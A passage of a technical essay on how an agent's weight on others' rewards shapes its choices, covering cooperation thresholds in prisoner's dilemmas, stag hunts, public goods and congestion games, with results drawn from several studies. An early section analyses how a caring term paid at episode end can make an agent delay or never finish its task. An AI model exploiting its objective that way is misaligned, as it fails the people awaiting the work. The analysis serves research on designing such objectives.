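Unlike a penalty for change, a caring term that rewards help adds helpful plans to the list worth doing as its weight rises. Suppose a plan loses the agent 12 points and gains someone else 6. Compared with doing nothing, its caring score is −12 + 6α, so the plan is worth doing at every α above 2. If a penalty with weight λ instead counts those 6 points as impact, the plan scores −12 − 6λ and never beats doing nothing.

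Raising λ therefore removes plans from the list until only those with no penalty are left, while raising α adds plans, including ones in which the agent loses more than others gain.

A term that counts only losses to others avoids both freezing and never finishing if the agent can do its task without harming anyone. However, the timing of a caring term can cause a separate problem.

### Putting off the end

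In the main formula that Alamdari and colleagues use, the caring term arrives only on the step that ends the task. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the next agent will lose 33 points, as the scripted agent in Craft-World did when it got the key back. An agent that carries on for ever loses

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

An agent that finishes after n steps has a return of

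−100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) − 0.99ⁿ × 33α = −100 + 0.99ⁿ × (100 − 33α).

If the last bracket is positive, finishing is better than carrying on, and the earlier the better. If it is negative, every extra step brings the return closer to −100 from below, so the agent does best by never finishing. The bracket changes sign at α = 100/33 (about 3.03), a caring share of 0.75, regardless of the task's length.

The discount factor makes a great deal of difference:

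| Discount factor γ | Loss from carrying on for ever | Finishing stops paying above α | Caring share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.03 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 30.3 | 0.97 |
| 1 | No limit | Never | – |

At γ = 0.9, an agent that gives the next agent less than a third of the weight it gives itself already refuses to finish. A time limit can have a similar effect without any discounting. Suppose the task takes 25 steps, and the episode stops after 200 with no caring term applied at the timeout. The agent then saves 175 points by finishing promptly, but it prefers to wait for the time limit once 33α exceeds 175, at an α of about 5.3.

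The 33 points in this example are what the next agent loses by doing its own job, not harm done by the first agent, but the formula counts them in full. A designer could remove much of the incentive to delay by subtracting the return the next agent could have expected from the starting state. A harmless finish would then add nothing to the score, and the agent would finish at any weight. The incentive would remain only for harm the agent can't avoid. For example, if finishing unavoidably takes 5 points from the next agent, the agent stops finishing above α = 20.

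### When the agent is certain to finish

In their 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues prove that the incentive never to finish disappears under three conditions:

- There is no discounting, so γ = 1.
- The agent's own reward is negative at every step, wherever it is.
- At least one policy is sure to finish eventually.

Under these conditions, every optimal policy finishes with probability 1, whatever the caring weight. Suppose an optimal policy had some chance of never finishing. The agent would then have that chance of losing points for ever, so its expected return would be minus infinity. A policy that is sure to finish has a finite return, even when a very large caring weight multiplies the next agent's losses, so the first policy could not be optimal.

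The table above shows what happens without the first condition. The second condition fails if the agent can wait somewhere without penalty, such as at a charging point. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for finishing and loses nothing itself by working or waiting. It then finishes only while 33α is below 50, so it stops finishing once α reaches about 1.5, even with γ = 1. If there were no reward for finishing, any positive weight would make it wait forever.

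Another remedy is to count the others' rewards as they occur, as Alamdari and colleagues did when both agents were in Craft-World together. The designer then needs to know the others' reward at each step instead of their expected return. The learning agent must also keep receiving its share of their rewards after it finishes its own task, until everyone is done. It then can't avoid being penalised for the others' losses by delaying. If a student is waiting for the stove and loses a point per step, a robot chef loses α points for every step it delays, so a higher weight makes it hurry.

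## At what weight do agents that care about one another start to cooperate?

In most of the earlier experiments, the bystander followed a fixed policy, so the agent could compare a known loss with a known gain. When two agents choose at the same time, both the loss and the gain depend on what the other does. An agent can therefore start to cooperate at one weight if it expects its partner to help, and at a different weight if it expects its partner to take advantage of it.

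### Two thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each decide to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. This version uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent defects whatever it expects the other agent to do, because defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish agents therefore get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

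The threshold is the agent's loss divided by the partner's gain, as before. If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating too and the partner gains 3, so the agent cooperates above α = 2/3, a caring share of 0.4. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so the threshold is α = 1/4, a caring share of 0.2.

An agent needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. When both would otherwise defect, the agent can raise the defector's payoff from 1 to 5 by giving up a single point of its own.

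Between shares of 0.2 and 0.4, the agent does the opposite of what it expects from its partner. Suppose both agents have a share of 0.3. If one cooperates and the other defects, neither wants to change, so this is a stable outcome, but nothing in the game settles which of them should be the one to cooperate. They can also both choose at random. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating beats defecting in the agent's blended score by

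5s − 1 − p

points. This is zero when p = 5s − 1, so at a share of 0.3 each agent cooperates half the time, and both cooperate in a quarter of rounds. As the share rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability p rises from 0 to 1. Two agents that care equally can therefore cooperate more and more often across this range, even though each one's best reply to a given action changes in a single step.

### Simulated agents with equal concern

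Albarracin and colleagues simulated this game with agents based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In these experiments, this is essentially the negative of the expected payoff, with the two players' payoffs weighted by the caring share. An agent can also infer from past rounds how its partner tends to behave, and it then gives some extra value to actions that help it learn more about its partner.

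Each pair played 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The agents considered only the current round and chose with some randomness. In the August 2026 revision of the study, these are the fractions of rounds in which both agents cooperated:

| Caring share | Caring weight α | Estimate from the payoffs | Simulated, with inference | Simulated, without inference |
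|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.007 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.054 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

The estimate assumes that each agent knows how often the other cooperates and chooses by the smoothing formula from earlier, at a temperature of 0.25. Its probability of cooperating is then the solution of

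p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(5s − 1 − p))),

and both cooperate in p² of the rounds. This simple calculation follows the simulation closely, so the payoffs and the randomness of the agents' choices explain most of the curve.

Without inference, the agents cooperate much less at a share of 0.3. An agent that always expected cooperation would cooperate 12% of the time at that share, so two such agents would both cooperate in about 1.4% of rounds, close to the 1.5% in the simulation.

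In a different calculation, for agents without inference, Albarracin and colleagues put the point of indifference at a share of 0.420 (α = 0.72). This is a little above 0.4 because they assumed that the partner cooperates 88% of the time if the agent cooperates and almost always if the agent defects. The curve is steepest at a share of 0.451 (α = 0.82).

At a share of 0.7, pairs settled into cooperation within about ten rounds and quickly returned to it after an isolated defection. At 0.1, they got stuck in mutual defection. Near the threshold, behaviour depended more on earlier rounds. With inference at a share of 0.35, an agent cooperated 67% of the time after cooperating twice in a row and 47% of the time after defecting twice.

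Two agents with a caring share of 0 never cooperated with each other, even though they inferred each other's behaviour, whereas two with a share of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. Making the weight negative changed almost nothing, because a selfish agent in this game already does what hurts its partner most.

### The partner an agent expects

Albarracin and colleagues also fixed the partner's share and varied only the agent's own. Mutual cooperation rose at a much lower share, from 49% of rounds at 0.20 to about 72% at 0.25, and the figures were almost the same whether the partner's share was 0.5 or 0.7. They conclude that the threshold depends on both agents' weights and on which of them the experimenter changes.

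The payoffs suggest that the agents acted as if they expected their partners to defect. An agent with that expectation has a threshold of 0.2, and the smoothing formula gives it cooperation rates of 50% at a weight of 0.20 and 73% at 0.25. The simulated rates were almost exactly the same, even though the partners in these runs mostly cooperated.

Another set of runs in the same study also had a partner with a share of 0.7 and no inference, but mutual cooperation was only 1.8% at a share of 0.2, 11.7% at 0.3 and 46.9% at 0.4. These rates are close to the 1.8%, 11.9% and 50% predicted for an agent that expects cooperation. The two sets of runs differ, but each fits one of the two thresholds. The early rise therefore probably reflects a wrong expectation about the partner. In this game, a partner that reliably cooperates raises the concern an agent needs, so the early rise shouldn't be read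 as evidence that a generous partner lowers it.

### How the payoffs move the threshold

Other versions of the game have different thresholds. This table lists the payoffs for defecting on a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector, in that order.

| Payoffs | Cooperates with a defector above | Cooperates with a cooperator above |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | α = 0.25 (s = 0.20) | α = 0.67 (s = 0.40) |
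| 4, 3, 2, 1 | α = 0.50 (s = 0.33) | α = 0.50 (s = 0.33) |
| 8, 5, 1, 0 | α = 0.14 (s = 0.13) | α = 0.60 (s = 0.38) |
| 1.2, 1, 0, −0.2 | α = 0.17 (s = 0.14) | α = 0.17 (s = 0.14) |
| 6, 5, 2, 0 | α = 0.50 (s = 0.33) | α = 0.20 (s = 0.17) |

A larger temptation to defect doesn't always mean that agents need more concern for each other to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues call the second row weak temptation and the third row high temptation. In a simplified setting at a share of 0.3, their agents cooperated with each other in 17% of rounds under weak temptation, 78% under the standard payoffs and 99% under high temptation. Under high temptation, an agent can gain more by defecting, but it also does its partner more harm, and an agent that cares takes both into account.

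These thresholds apply only to a weighted sum of payoffs. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) instead combines altruism with a fairness rule based on the logarithms of payoffs, so its thresholds are ratios of logarithms and can't be converted to α. Under such a rule, an extra point counts for more when it goes to someone who has few points, and leaving a partner with almost nothing counts as a very large loss.

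### Looking more than one round ahead

An agent that plans ahead may have a selfish reason to cooperate if its partner responds to what it does. The best-known responsive strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

An agent with no caring weight can still cooperate if it correctly predicts what its partner will do. Suppose it faces tit-for-tat and looks two rounds ahead. If it cooperates now and defects next time, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 points. If it defects twice, it gets 5 + 1 = 6. It therefore cooperates now, and if it repeats the same calculation after every round, it keeps cooperating.

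Albarracin and colleagues had agents with a caring share of 0.3 play against tit-for-tat. When the agents looked two rounds ahead instead of considering only the current round, their cooperation rate rose from 47% to 95% and their average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93.

When an agent's partner had the same caring share but considered only the current round, planning three rounds ahead slightly reduced mutual cooperation, from 19.5% to 14.1% at a share of 0.3 and from 52.9% to 46.1% at 0.4. These partners hardly responded to the agent's last move, so cooperating now did little to secure cooperation later. At shares of 0.5 and above, planning made almost no difference.

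Planning can therefore lower the weight an agent needs to cooperate with a particular partner, but not the weight that guarantees cooperation with any partner. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds that the latter is the same for a single round as for a fixed number of rounds.

### Stag hunts, where trust matters more than concern

In the last row of the payoff table, the order of the thresholds is reversed. Between α = 0.2 and 0.5, the agent does what it expects its partner to do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so the outcome depends on where the pair starts.

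Game theorists call this situation a *stag hunt*. Two players can hunt a stag together for a large reward or forage alone for a small, safe one, but a player who hunts the stag alone does badly. Even selfish players will keep hunting together once each trusts the other to turn up, but the caring share can make this cooperation easier to reach.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents with a linear caring share, the same s as here. In their basic game, hunting together brings each player 2 points and foraging brings 1, while the payoff for hunting alone varies. Suppose a lone hunter gets −2. An agent then hunts only if it thinks the chance that its partner will hunt is at least

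0.75 × (1 − s).

A selfish agent needs to be 75% sure that its partner will hunt the stag before it will do the same. An agent that cares about its partner as much as itself needs to be only 37.5% sure, partly because it also wants to avoid leaving its partner to hunt alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in every two-player stag hunt there is a share above which an agent leads the pair to hunt together from any mixed starting point. Below that share, caring about the partner makes this outcome more likely but does not guarantee it. With the payoffs above, the share is 1, because hunting alone does not benefit a partner who forages.

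The experiments tested only agents that gave others' welfare a share of 0 or 0.5, so they can't show the share at which cooperation starts. In pairs, making one agent care helped almost as much as making both care. In groups of five, the effect depended on who met whom. One caring agent greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the others met only that agent, but it had little influence when everyone met everyone. In another game, where the group's success depended on the lowest effort any player made, the players coordinated poorly even when all five cared.

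The agents also had to discover the good outcome by chance before they could learn to prefer it. In a grid world where plants ripened if nobody picked them, one caring agent could often teach the other to wait. In another grid world, where a stag chased the nearest agent, one caring agent made little difference. The chased agent usually met the stag alone, so it learned to run away.

### Learning with a linear weight

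Larger games have no single "cooperate" action, so researchers look for a change in how agents behave overall. In *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) multiplied an agent's own reward by 1 − λ and the sum of everyone's rewards by λ. That sum includes the agent's own reward, so the agent's own reward has a total weight of 1 and each other agent's reward has a weight of λ. λ is therefore the caring weight α, and a value of 1 means equal concern, not pure altruism.

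The first test was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 15, 10, 5 and 0. One player also had a third action, "sacrifice", which left it with nothing and gave the other player 21. Both players defected at weights up to 0.3 and cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. At weights of 0.9 and above, the player with the third action chose "sacrifice".

Based on the payoffs, these changes should occur at α = 0.5 and α = 10/11, about 0.91. The second prediction fits the result closely, but cooperation began at a slightly lower weight than predicted. At a weight of 0.4, cooperating with a cooperator scores 14 and defecting scores 15. Ivanov and colleagues don't explain the early cooperation, but agents that learn at the same time may not settle on their best replies when the scores are so close. When the agent sacrifices, it loses 10 points and the other player gains 11, so the action isn't self-sacrifice in the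 strict sense, despite its name.

The BAROCCO method trains one estimate of the agent's own future reward and another of the group's, and combines them when the agent acts. The test world, Eldorado, has two agents that need food and water to survive. Either agent can attack the other, injuring it and stealing its supplies. An agent earns 1 point for surviving 1,000 steps and loses 1 point for dying earlier. Selfish agents fought and survived for about 800 steps on average.

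With one of the two learning methods, agents refrained from fighting and survived at weights above 0.3. At 0.3 and below, they began to fight again and their survival dropped sharply. This threshold of about α = 0.3 corresponds to a caring share of 0.23, but the conversion is approximate because the network that estimates each agent's contribution to the group can also change its scale.

Ivanov and colleagues say that such a threshold agrees with a game-theoretic analysis by Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), who also trained agents on a blend of their own and shared rewards. With the other learning method, the agents in Eldorado did best at an intermediate weight of 0.5, and Ivanov and colleagues note that Durugkar and colleagues had found something similar. (Groups can also do worse when everyone cares more, which the next section takes up.)

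In Harvest, a game in which five agents pick apples that regrow more slowly when few are left, the harvest improved steadily as the weight rose, with no threshold for cooperation under that learning method. Selfish agents stripped the trees and gathered about 200 apples per episode, while agents with a weight of 1 gathered more than 800. A gradual improvement would be expected because the ratio of loss to gain from leaving an apple depends on how many apples are nearby.

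### The least concern that removes a dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, set out to measure the smallest weight that makes a group cooperate. In their experiments, each agent keeps a fraction k of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, who do the same. With n agents, this gives each of the others a caring weight of

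α = (1 − k) / ((n − 1) × k).

In a version of their worked example, four people each have $1 and can contribute to a public fund. The fund triples the first 50 cents each person contributes, doubles the rest, and splits the total equally among the four. For every dollar contributed at the triple rate, the contributor gets back 75 cents, losing 25 cents, and the three others gain $2.25 in total. People therefore contribute their first 50 cents when α is above 0.11. At the double rate, the contributor loses 50 cents per dollar and the others gain $1.50, so people contribute everything when α is above 0.33.

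In a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, cooperating always raises the group's total, so the others gain more than the agent loses. The threshold therefore can't be higher than α = 1, where agents care equally about everyone. At that weight, they should always prefer to cooperate, provided they can find out how.

For games too complex to solve by hand, Willis and colleagues trained agents to be selfish and then made them share more and more of their rewards. They started with selfish agents because a weight that can overcome selfish behaviour they have already learned should also work from easier starting points. They trained each group five times with different seeds.

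| Weight on each of the other six agents | Fraction of own reward kept | Average group reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 524 | 30 |

In this seven-agent game, the group's reward almost doubles between α = 0.33 and α = 0.40 and then levels off. The results also vary much less between runs above the transition. The weight applies to each of the six other agents, so at α = 0.40 an agent gives the six others combined 2.4 times as much weight as it gives itself.

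Group size itself can create a dilemma. Before introducing any sharing, Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents in Commons Harvest, another apple-picking game. Groups of two to four kept their apples growing in all five runs, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. An agent that picks too many apples keeps the whole benefit, while everyone shares the damage to future harvests, so the agent bears less of that damage in a larger group.

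### Targets that look like weights

Several well-known experiments report a social value orientation in degrees, but this angle is a target for how rewards are divided, and tan θ doesn't convert it to α. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent its own reward minus a penalty for the distance between the target angle and the angle that describes how rewards are actually divided between the agent and the average of the others.

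At a target of 45°, there is no penalty when the agent and the others earn the same amount, whether that is 1 point each or 100. An agent that earns less than the others could reduce its penalty by making them poorer, which a positive caring weight would never give it a reason to do. At 90°, the agent's own reward still counts in full, so it differs from the purely altruistic agent at the bottom of the table in the first section.

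The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In HarvestPatch, apples stop growing in a patch once an agent takes the patch's last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the average total reward of the group.

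| Target, or average target | HarvestPatch, same targets | HarvestPatch, varied targets | Cleanup, same targets | Cleanup, varied targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 553 | – | 0 |
| 30° | – | 659 | – | 2 |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 861 | – | 319 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

In Cleanup, rewards barely change up to 45° and then rise steeply. At 60°, the standard deviation is 335, which is larger than the average, so some populations probably learned to keep the river clean while others never did. In HarvestPatch, rewards rise more gradually.

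The angle did influence individual behaviour. In a population with varied targets averaging 75°, McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and were more likely to start cleaning while there were still apples to pick. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used the same kind of target in a coin game. Two players of different colours each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. At a target of 0°, agents took every coin, and their combined score stayed around zero. At 45°, they learned to leave each other's coins alone, and their combined score rose markedly.

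These two settings don't show at what weight cooperation starts. With a linear weight, the threshold would be α = 0.5, because the agent gains 1 point by taking the wrong coin and the other player loses 2. If the other player would otherwise have collected the coin, that player loses 3 points in total, and the threshold falls to α = 0.33.

Random actions weakened the effect of caring. As the researchers replaced more of the agents' moves with random ones, the 45° agents became worse at avoiding the wrong coins. But people who played against the agents preferred a selfish agent that acted at random half the time to a selfish agent that always followed its policy.

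### When only one side cares

In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any agent that cares enough to sustain mutual cooperation can also be exploited. It starts cooperating with defectors at a caring share of 0.2, but needs 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator.

Albarracin and colleagues paired a selfish agent with one whose share was 0.6. The caring agent cooperated, the selfish one defected, and their payoffs differed by 4.99 points per round, out of a possible 5. Against a partner that always defected, the caring agent earned nothing over 100 rounds, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly.

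At a share of 0.6, cooperating with a defector is the best policy by the caring agent's own objective. Cooperating scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting scores 1. It also earns the pair 5 points per round instead of 2. Better predictions would not change the agent's choice. Of the fixed strategies the researchers tried, only tit-for-tat gave both sides a good result, at 2.98 points each.

But whether an agent can be exploited depends on which threshold is higher. With payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 0, an agent with α between 0.2 and 0.5 cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so a constant weight protects it as long as it predicts its partner correctly. A designer who knows the payoffs could look for such a range. The other four games in the payoff table have no such range, because the threshold for cooperating with defectors is the same as the one for cooperating with cooperators,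 or lower.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a caring agent may be exploited outside stag hunts, and they recommend strategies that cooperate only if the partner does. Albarracin and colleagues suggest making the caring weight depend on how much the partner seems to care, but they haven't tested this.

### Giving that depends on the partner

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind, called LASE. At each step, an agent gives away part of its reward and gives more to partners whose actions have helped it.

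To decide how much to give, the agent estimates the value to itself of the partner's action and subtracts the average value of the actions it expected the partner to take. It divides the result by the difference in value between the partner's best and worst possible actions. If the partner did worse than expected, the agent gives nothing. In larger groups, it also divides by the number of other agents so that it can't give away more than it has.

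A gift makes the recipient, not the giver, care about the other agent, because part of the recipient's reward now comes from the giver's success. If two agents each give away a quarter of their rewards, each keeps three quarters of its own and receives a quarter of the other's, so each has a caring weight of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. This weight is linear, but it changes from step to step, and each agent partly controls the other's weight.

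Kong and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, in which both thresholds are at α = 1/6. Two agents would reach that weight if each gave the other one seventh of its reward. Ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. In a mathematical analysis, LASE agents settled on cooperating more than half the time in prisoner's dilemmas, and always in stag hunts. Kong and colleagues also report that LASE promoted cooperation in larger games without making rewards less equal, and that LASE agents protected themselves from uncooperative partners.

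A drawback of the formula is that it rewards partners for being better than expected. Suppose the agent cooperates and expects its partner to cooperate with probability q. If the partner does cooperate, the formula, applied to the current round alone, gives it a share 1 − q of the agent's reward. The partner gets half if the agent thought it equally likely to cooperate or defect, and nothing if the agent was certain it would cooperate. When q is above 6/7, the gift is less than the one seventh that both sides need to give. This may partly explain why the probability of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stays below 1.

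## Can agents care too much for the good of all?

If one agent learns while everyone else follows a fixed policy, and its rewards and theirs are in the same units, raising the weight on others' welfare past α = 1 can't benefit the group as a whole. When everyone cares and everyone adapts, α = 1 is no longer a threshold, and more concern can leave all of them worse off, sometimes at weights well below 1.

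### Why the total peaks at equal weight

At α = 1, the agent's score R + αW equals the total, R + W, so the best policy at that weight has the highest total of any policy the agent could follow.

The exchange argument from earlier shows what happens at higher weights. Let policy 1 be best at some weight α₁ of at least 1, and policy 2 at a larger weight α₂. The others do at least as well under policy 2, so W₂ − W₁ is zero or more, and

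R₁ − R₂ ≥ α₁(W₂ − W₁) ≥ W₂ − W₁.

When an agent's weight on others' welfare, α, is already above 1, raising it further makes the agent lose at least as much as the others gain, so total welfare stays level or falls. Below α = 1, total welfare stays level or rises as the weight increases, because the agent loses no more than the others gain.

The damage is also limited. The agent gives up at most α points for each extra point the others gain, so the total falls by at most α − 1 times their extra gain, compared with the best policy at α = 1. If the others gain 10 more points at α = 2 than at α = 1, the total is at most 10 points lower.

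If the formula averages over five others instead of adding up their returns, the peak is at a weight of 5 on the average.

Suppose that carrying wood and a hammer for the next agent in Craft-World takes the first agent k extra steps and saves the second agent k steps. If that were all, the agents would only be trading steps. The first would start carrying just above α = 1, and the total would stay level. But the first agent also loses 12 points for leaving extra wood, so it gives up k + 12 points to save the other k. It starts carrying at

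α = 1 + 12/k,

and the pair is then 12 points worse off, whatever k is, which fits the fall in their average return in the experiment. With k = 6, the carrying starts at α = 3.

Caring too little can be much worse than caring too much. In the version of Craft-World with both agents present at once, a selfish agent leaves the pair 89 points short of the best total, while with an agent that gives very high weight to the other's welfare, the pair still reaches that total.

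### When a weight above 1 makes sense

The proof assumes that W includes everyone the agent affects and measures their gains and losses correctly. If it doesn't, a weight above 1 on the measured return may amount to equal weight on the true return.

Suppose ten students with the same needs will use a kitchen, but the robot chef's objective includes only one of them. Although a favour that loses the chef 4 points and gains each student 1 is worth doing overall, the chef won't do it at α = 1, because its objective counts only one student's gain. Raising the weight on that student to α = 10 corrects this. The correction works only if the people left out want the same thing. In the garden experiment, a weight of 10 on the gardener led the agent to build a fence that was in someone else's way.

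Similarly, a higher weight can make up for an understated harm. If the gardener's reward falls by 20 points when someone tramples the garden, but the true loss is 60, a weight of 3 makes the agent count the full loss. The same weight would triple every loss that the designer had measured correctly, so it is better to correct the 20-point figure where possible.

Discounting is a smaller reason to give others' welfare a weight (α) above 1. The formula from Alamdari and colleagues adds the others' return when the agent finishes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent deciding 25 steps before the end counts that return at 78% of its value, so α must be 1.29 for a point gained by the others to offset a point the agent loses now.

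### Gifts that nobody should buy

The proof no longer applies to the group once the other agents adapt too. Each agent with α = 1 still makes the choice that gives the highest total welfare given what the others do, but the agents may settle on a combination of choices that is bad for all of them.

Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, describes a game called the *altruist's dilemma*, which Heckathorn had introduced in 1991. Suppose two relatives can each buy the other a gift that costs 3 points and is worth 2 to the person who receives it:

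| | Other gives | Other gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives | −1, −1 | −3, 2 |
| Agent gives nothing | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Two selfish relatives give nothing, which is also best for the pair, while two who consider only each other both give and each end up a point worse off. In Heckathorn's own example, the senior members of a family decided that the adults were spending too much on holiday gifts, so they had each adult draw one name from a hat and buy a gift for that person only.

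The prisoner's dilemma and the altruist's dilemma differ only in whether the recipient gains more from a gift than the giver loses. An agent gives when α exceeds the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Here the giver loses 3 points and the recipient gains 2, so the threshold is 1.5, and agents that care enough to give lower the total. If the recipient gained 4 points, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 0.75, and giving would raise the total.

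So far, a weight of 1 is still safe. Now suppose that a one-sided gift is embarrassing and takes a further point from each person:

| | Other gives | Other gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives | −1, −1 | −4, 1 |
| Agent gives nothing | 1, −4 | 0, 0 |

An agent that stops giving while the other continues gains 2 points, and the other loses 3, so it keeps giving if α, the weight it puts on the other's welfare, is above 2/3. An agent that starts giving alone loses 4 points, and the other gains 1, so it starts only if α is above 4. Between those weights, two agents that already give to each other will continue, and two that don't will not start. Similarly, two relatives who care equally about each other can exchange unwanted gifts for years because neither wants to stop first.

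*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) shows that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have. It also shows that, even without a coordination problem, agents who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can produce lower total welfare than selfish agents.

### Caring enough to be generous but not enough to hold back

A small example shows how the second result can happen. Mia decides whether to lock a food cupboard, and a flatmate, Leo, decides whether to take a little or a lot. If Mia locks it, Leo can only take a lot by breaking the lock. Mia's payoff comes first:

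| | Leo takes a little | Leo takes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Mia locks the cupboard | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| Mia leaves it open | 2, 6 | −5, 10 |

Suppose both have the same caring weight. Below α = 1/3, Mia locks the cupboard and the total is 6. Between about 0.44 and 0.57, Mia leaves it open whatever Leo does, but Leo still takes a lot, since that gains Leo 4 points and loses Mia 7. The total is 5. Above 0.57, Leo holds back and the total rises to 8. Moderate concern is therefore worse for the pair than either selfishness or equal concern. (Between 1/3 and 0.44, no fixed pair of choices is stable.)

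So far only Mia is worse off than if both flatmates were selfish. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that everyone can lose, because altruists are open to exploitation and may do something undesirable in advance to discourage it.

Suppose Mia can store the food at a neighbour's flat, which leaves Mia and Leo with 2 points each. At α = 0.5, this scores 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 by Mia's objective. Keeping the food at home scores 0, because Mia would leave the cupboard open and Leo would take a lot. Mia therefore moves the food, and they get 2 points each, compared with 3 each if both were selfish.

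Bernheim and Stark add that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a caring agent may prefer being exploited to defecting in return, so its threat to defect isn't believable.

Transfers of money don't necessarily solve the problem either. Stark (1993) finds in *Nonmarket Transfers and Altruism* that when two people start to care more about each other, they give more and have fewer conflicts, but both may end up worse off.

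### A contest of politeness

Above α = 1, agents can also waste time trying to give way. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway together. The one that goes second loses 1 point, and while both wait, each loses c points per unit of time.

Going second scores −1 under a robot's own objective, and going first scores −α because the other robot then loses the point. When α is greater than 1, each robot prefers to go second by a margin of α − 1, so both stand back.

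In the mixed equilibrium, each robot picks its moment to go at random, and neither can do better by changing how it picks. Let h be the rate at which a robot gives in and goes first. Waiting a little longer loses a robot c(1 + α) per unit of time, counting its concern for the other's delay, and gives it a chance of gaining α − 1 if the other goes. The two must balance:

h(α − 1) = c(1 + α).

Either robot can end the wait, so it ends at a rate of 2h. The average wait is therefore

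1/(2h) = (α − 1) / (2c(1 + α)).

Below α = 1, each robot wants to go first. If they block the doorway until one backs off, the same calculation applies with 1 − α in place of α − 1. These are the results for c = 0.1:

| Caring weight α | Caring share s | Each robot wants to go | Average wait | Points the pair loses by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | First | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | First | 1.67 | 0.33 |
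| 1 | 0.5 | Either | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Second | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | Second | 4.09 | 0.82 |

The last column doesn't depend on c, because robots that lose more by waiting give in sooner. It is also the same for selfishness and excessive concern, so a share of 1/3 wastes as much as a share of 2/3. As α grows without limit, the pair's loss from waiting approaches one point, which is as much as they were trying to spare each other.

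A convention, such as the robot on the right going first, would avoid the wait at any weight. Pairing a robot above α = 1 with one below 1 would also avoid it, because the two would prefer different places in the queue.

### Traffic

Researchers have worked out how bad such outcomes can get in *congestion games*, where players choose among roads or machines that slow down as more players use them. Their measure, the *price of anarchy*, is the total delay in the worst stable outcome divided by the lowest possible total. A ratio of 3 means players can get stuck with three times as much delay as necessary.

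Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, studied players who all care equally, on roads where delay rises in a straight line with traffic. They used the caring share. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, restate the result with a weight that equals α and goes no higher than 1:

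(5 + 4α) / (2 + α).

For shares above one half, Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, gives the other part of the result, which becomes 2 + α on the common scale. Bilò also gives the figures for a simpler game in which each player picks one machine from the same list:

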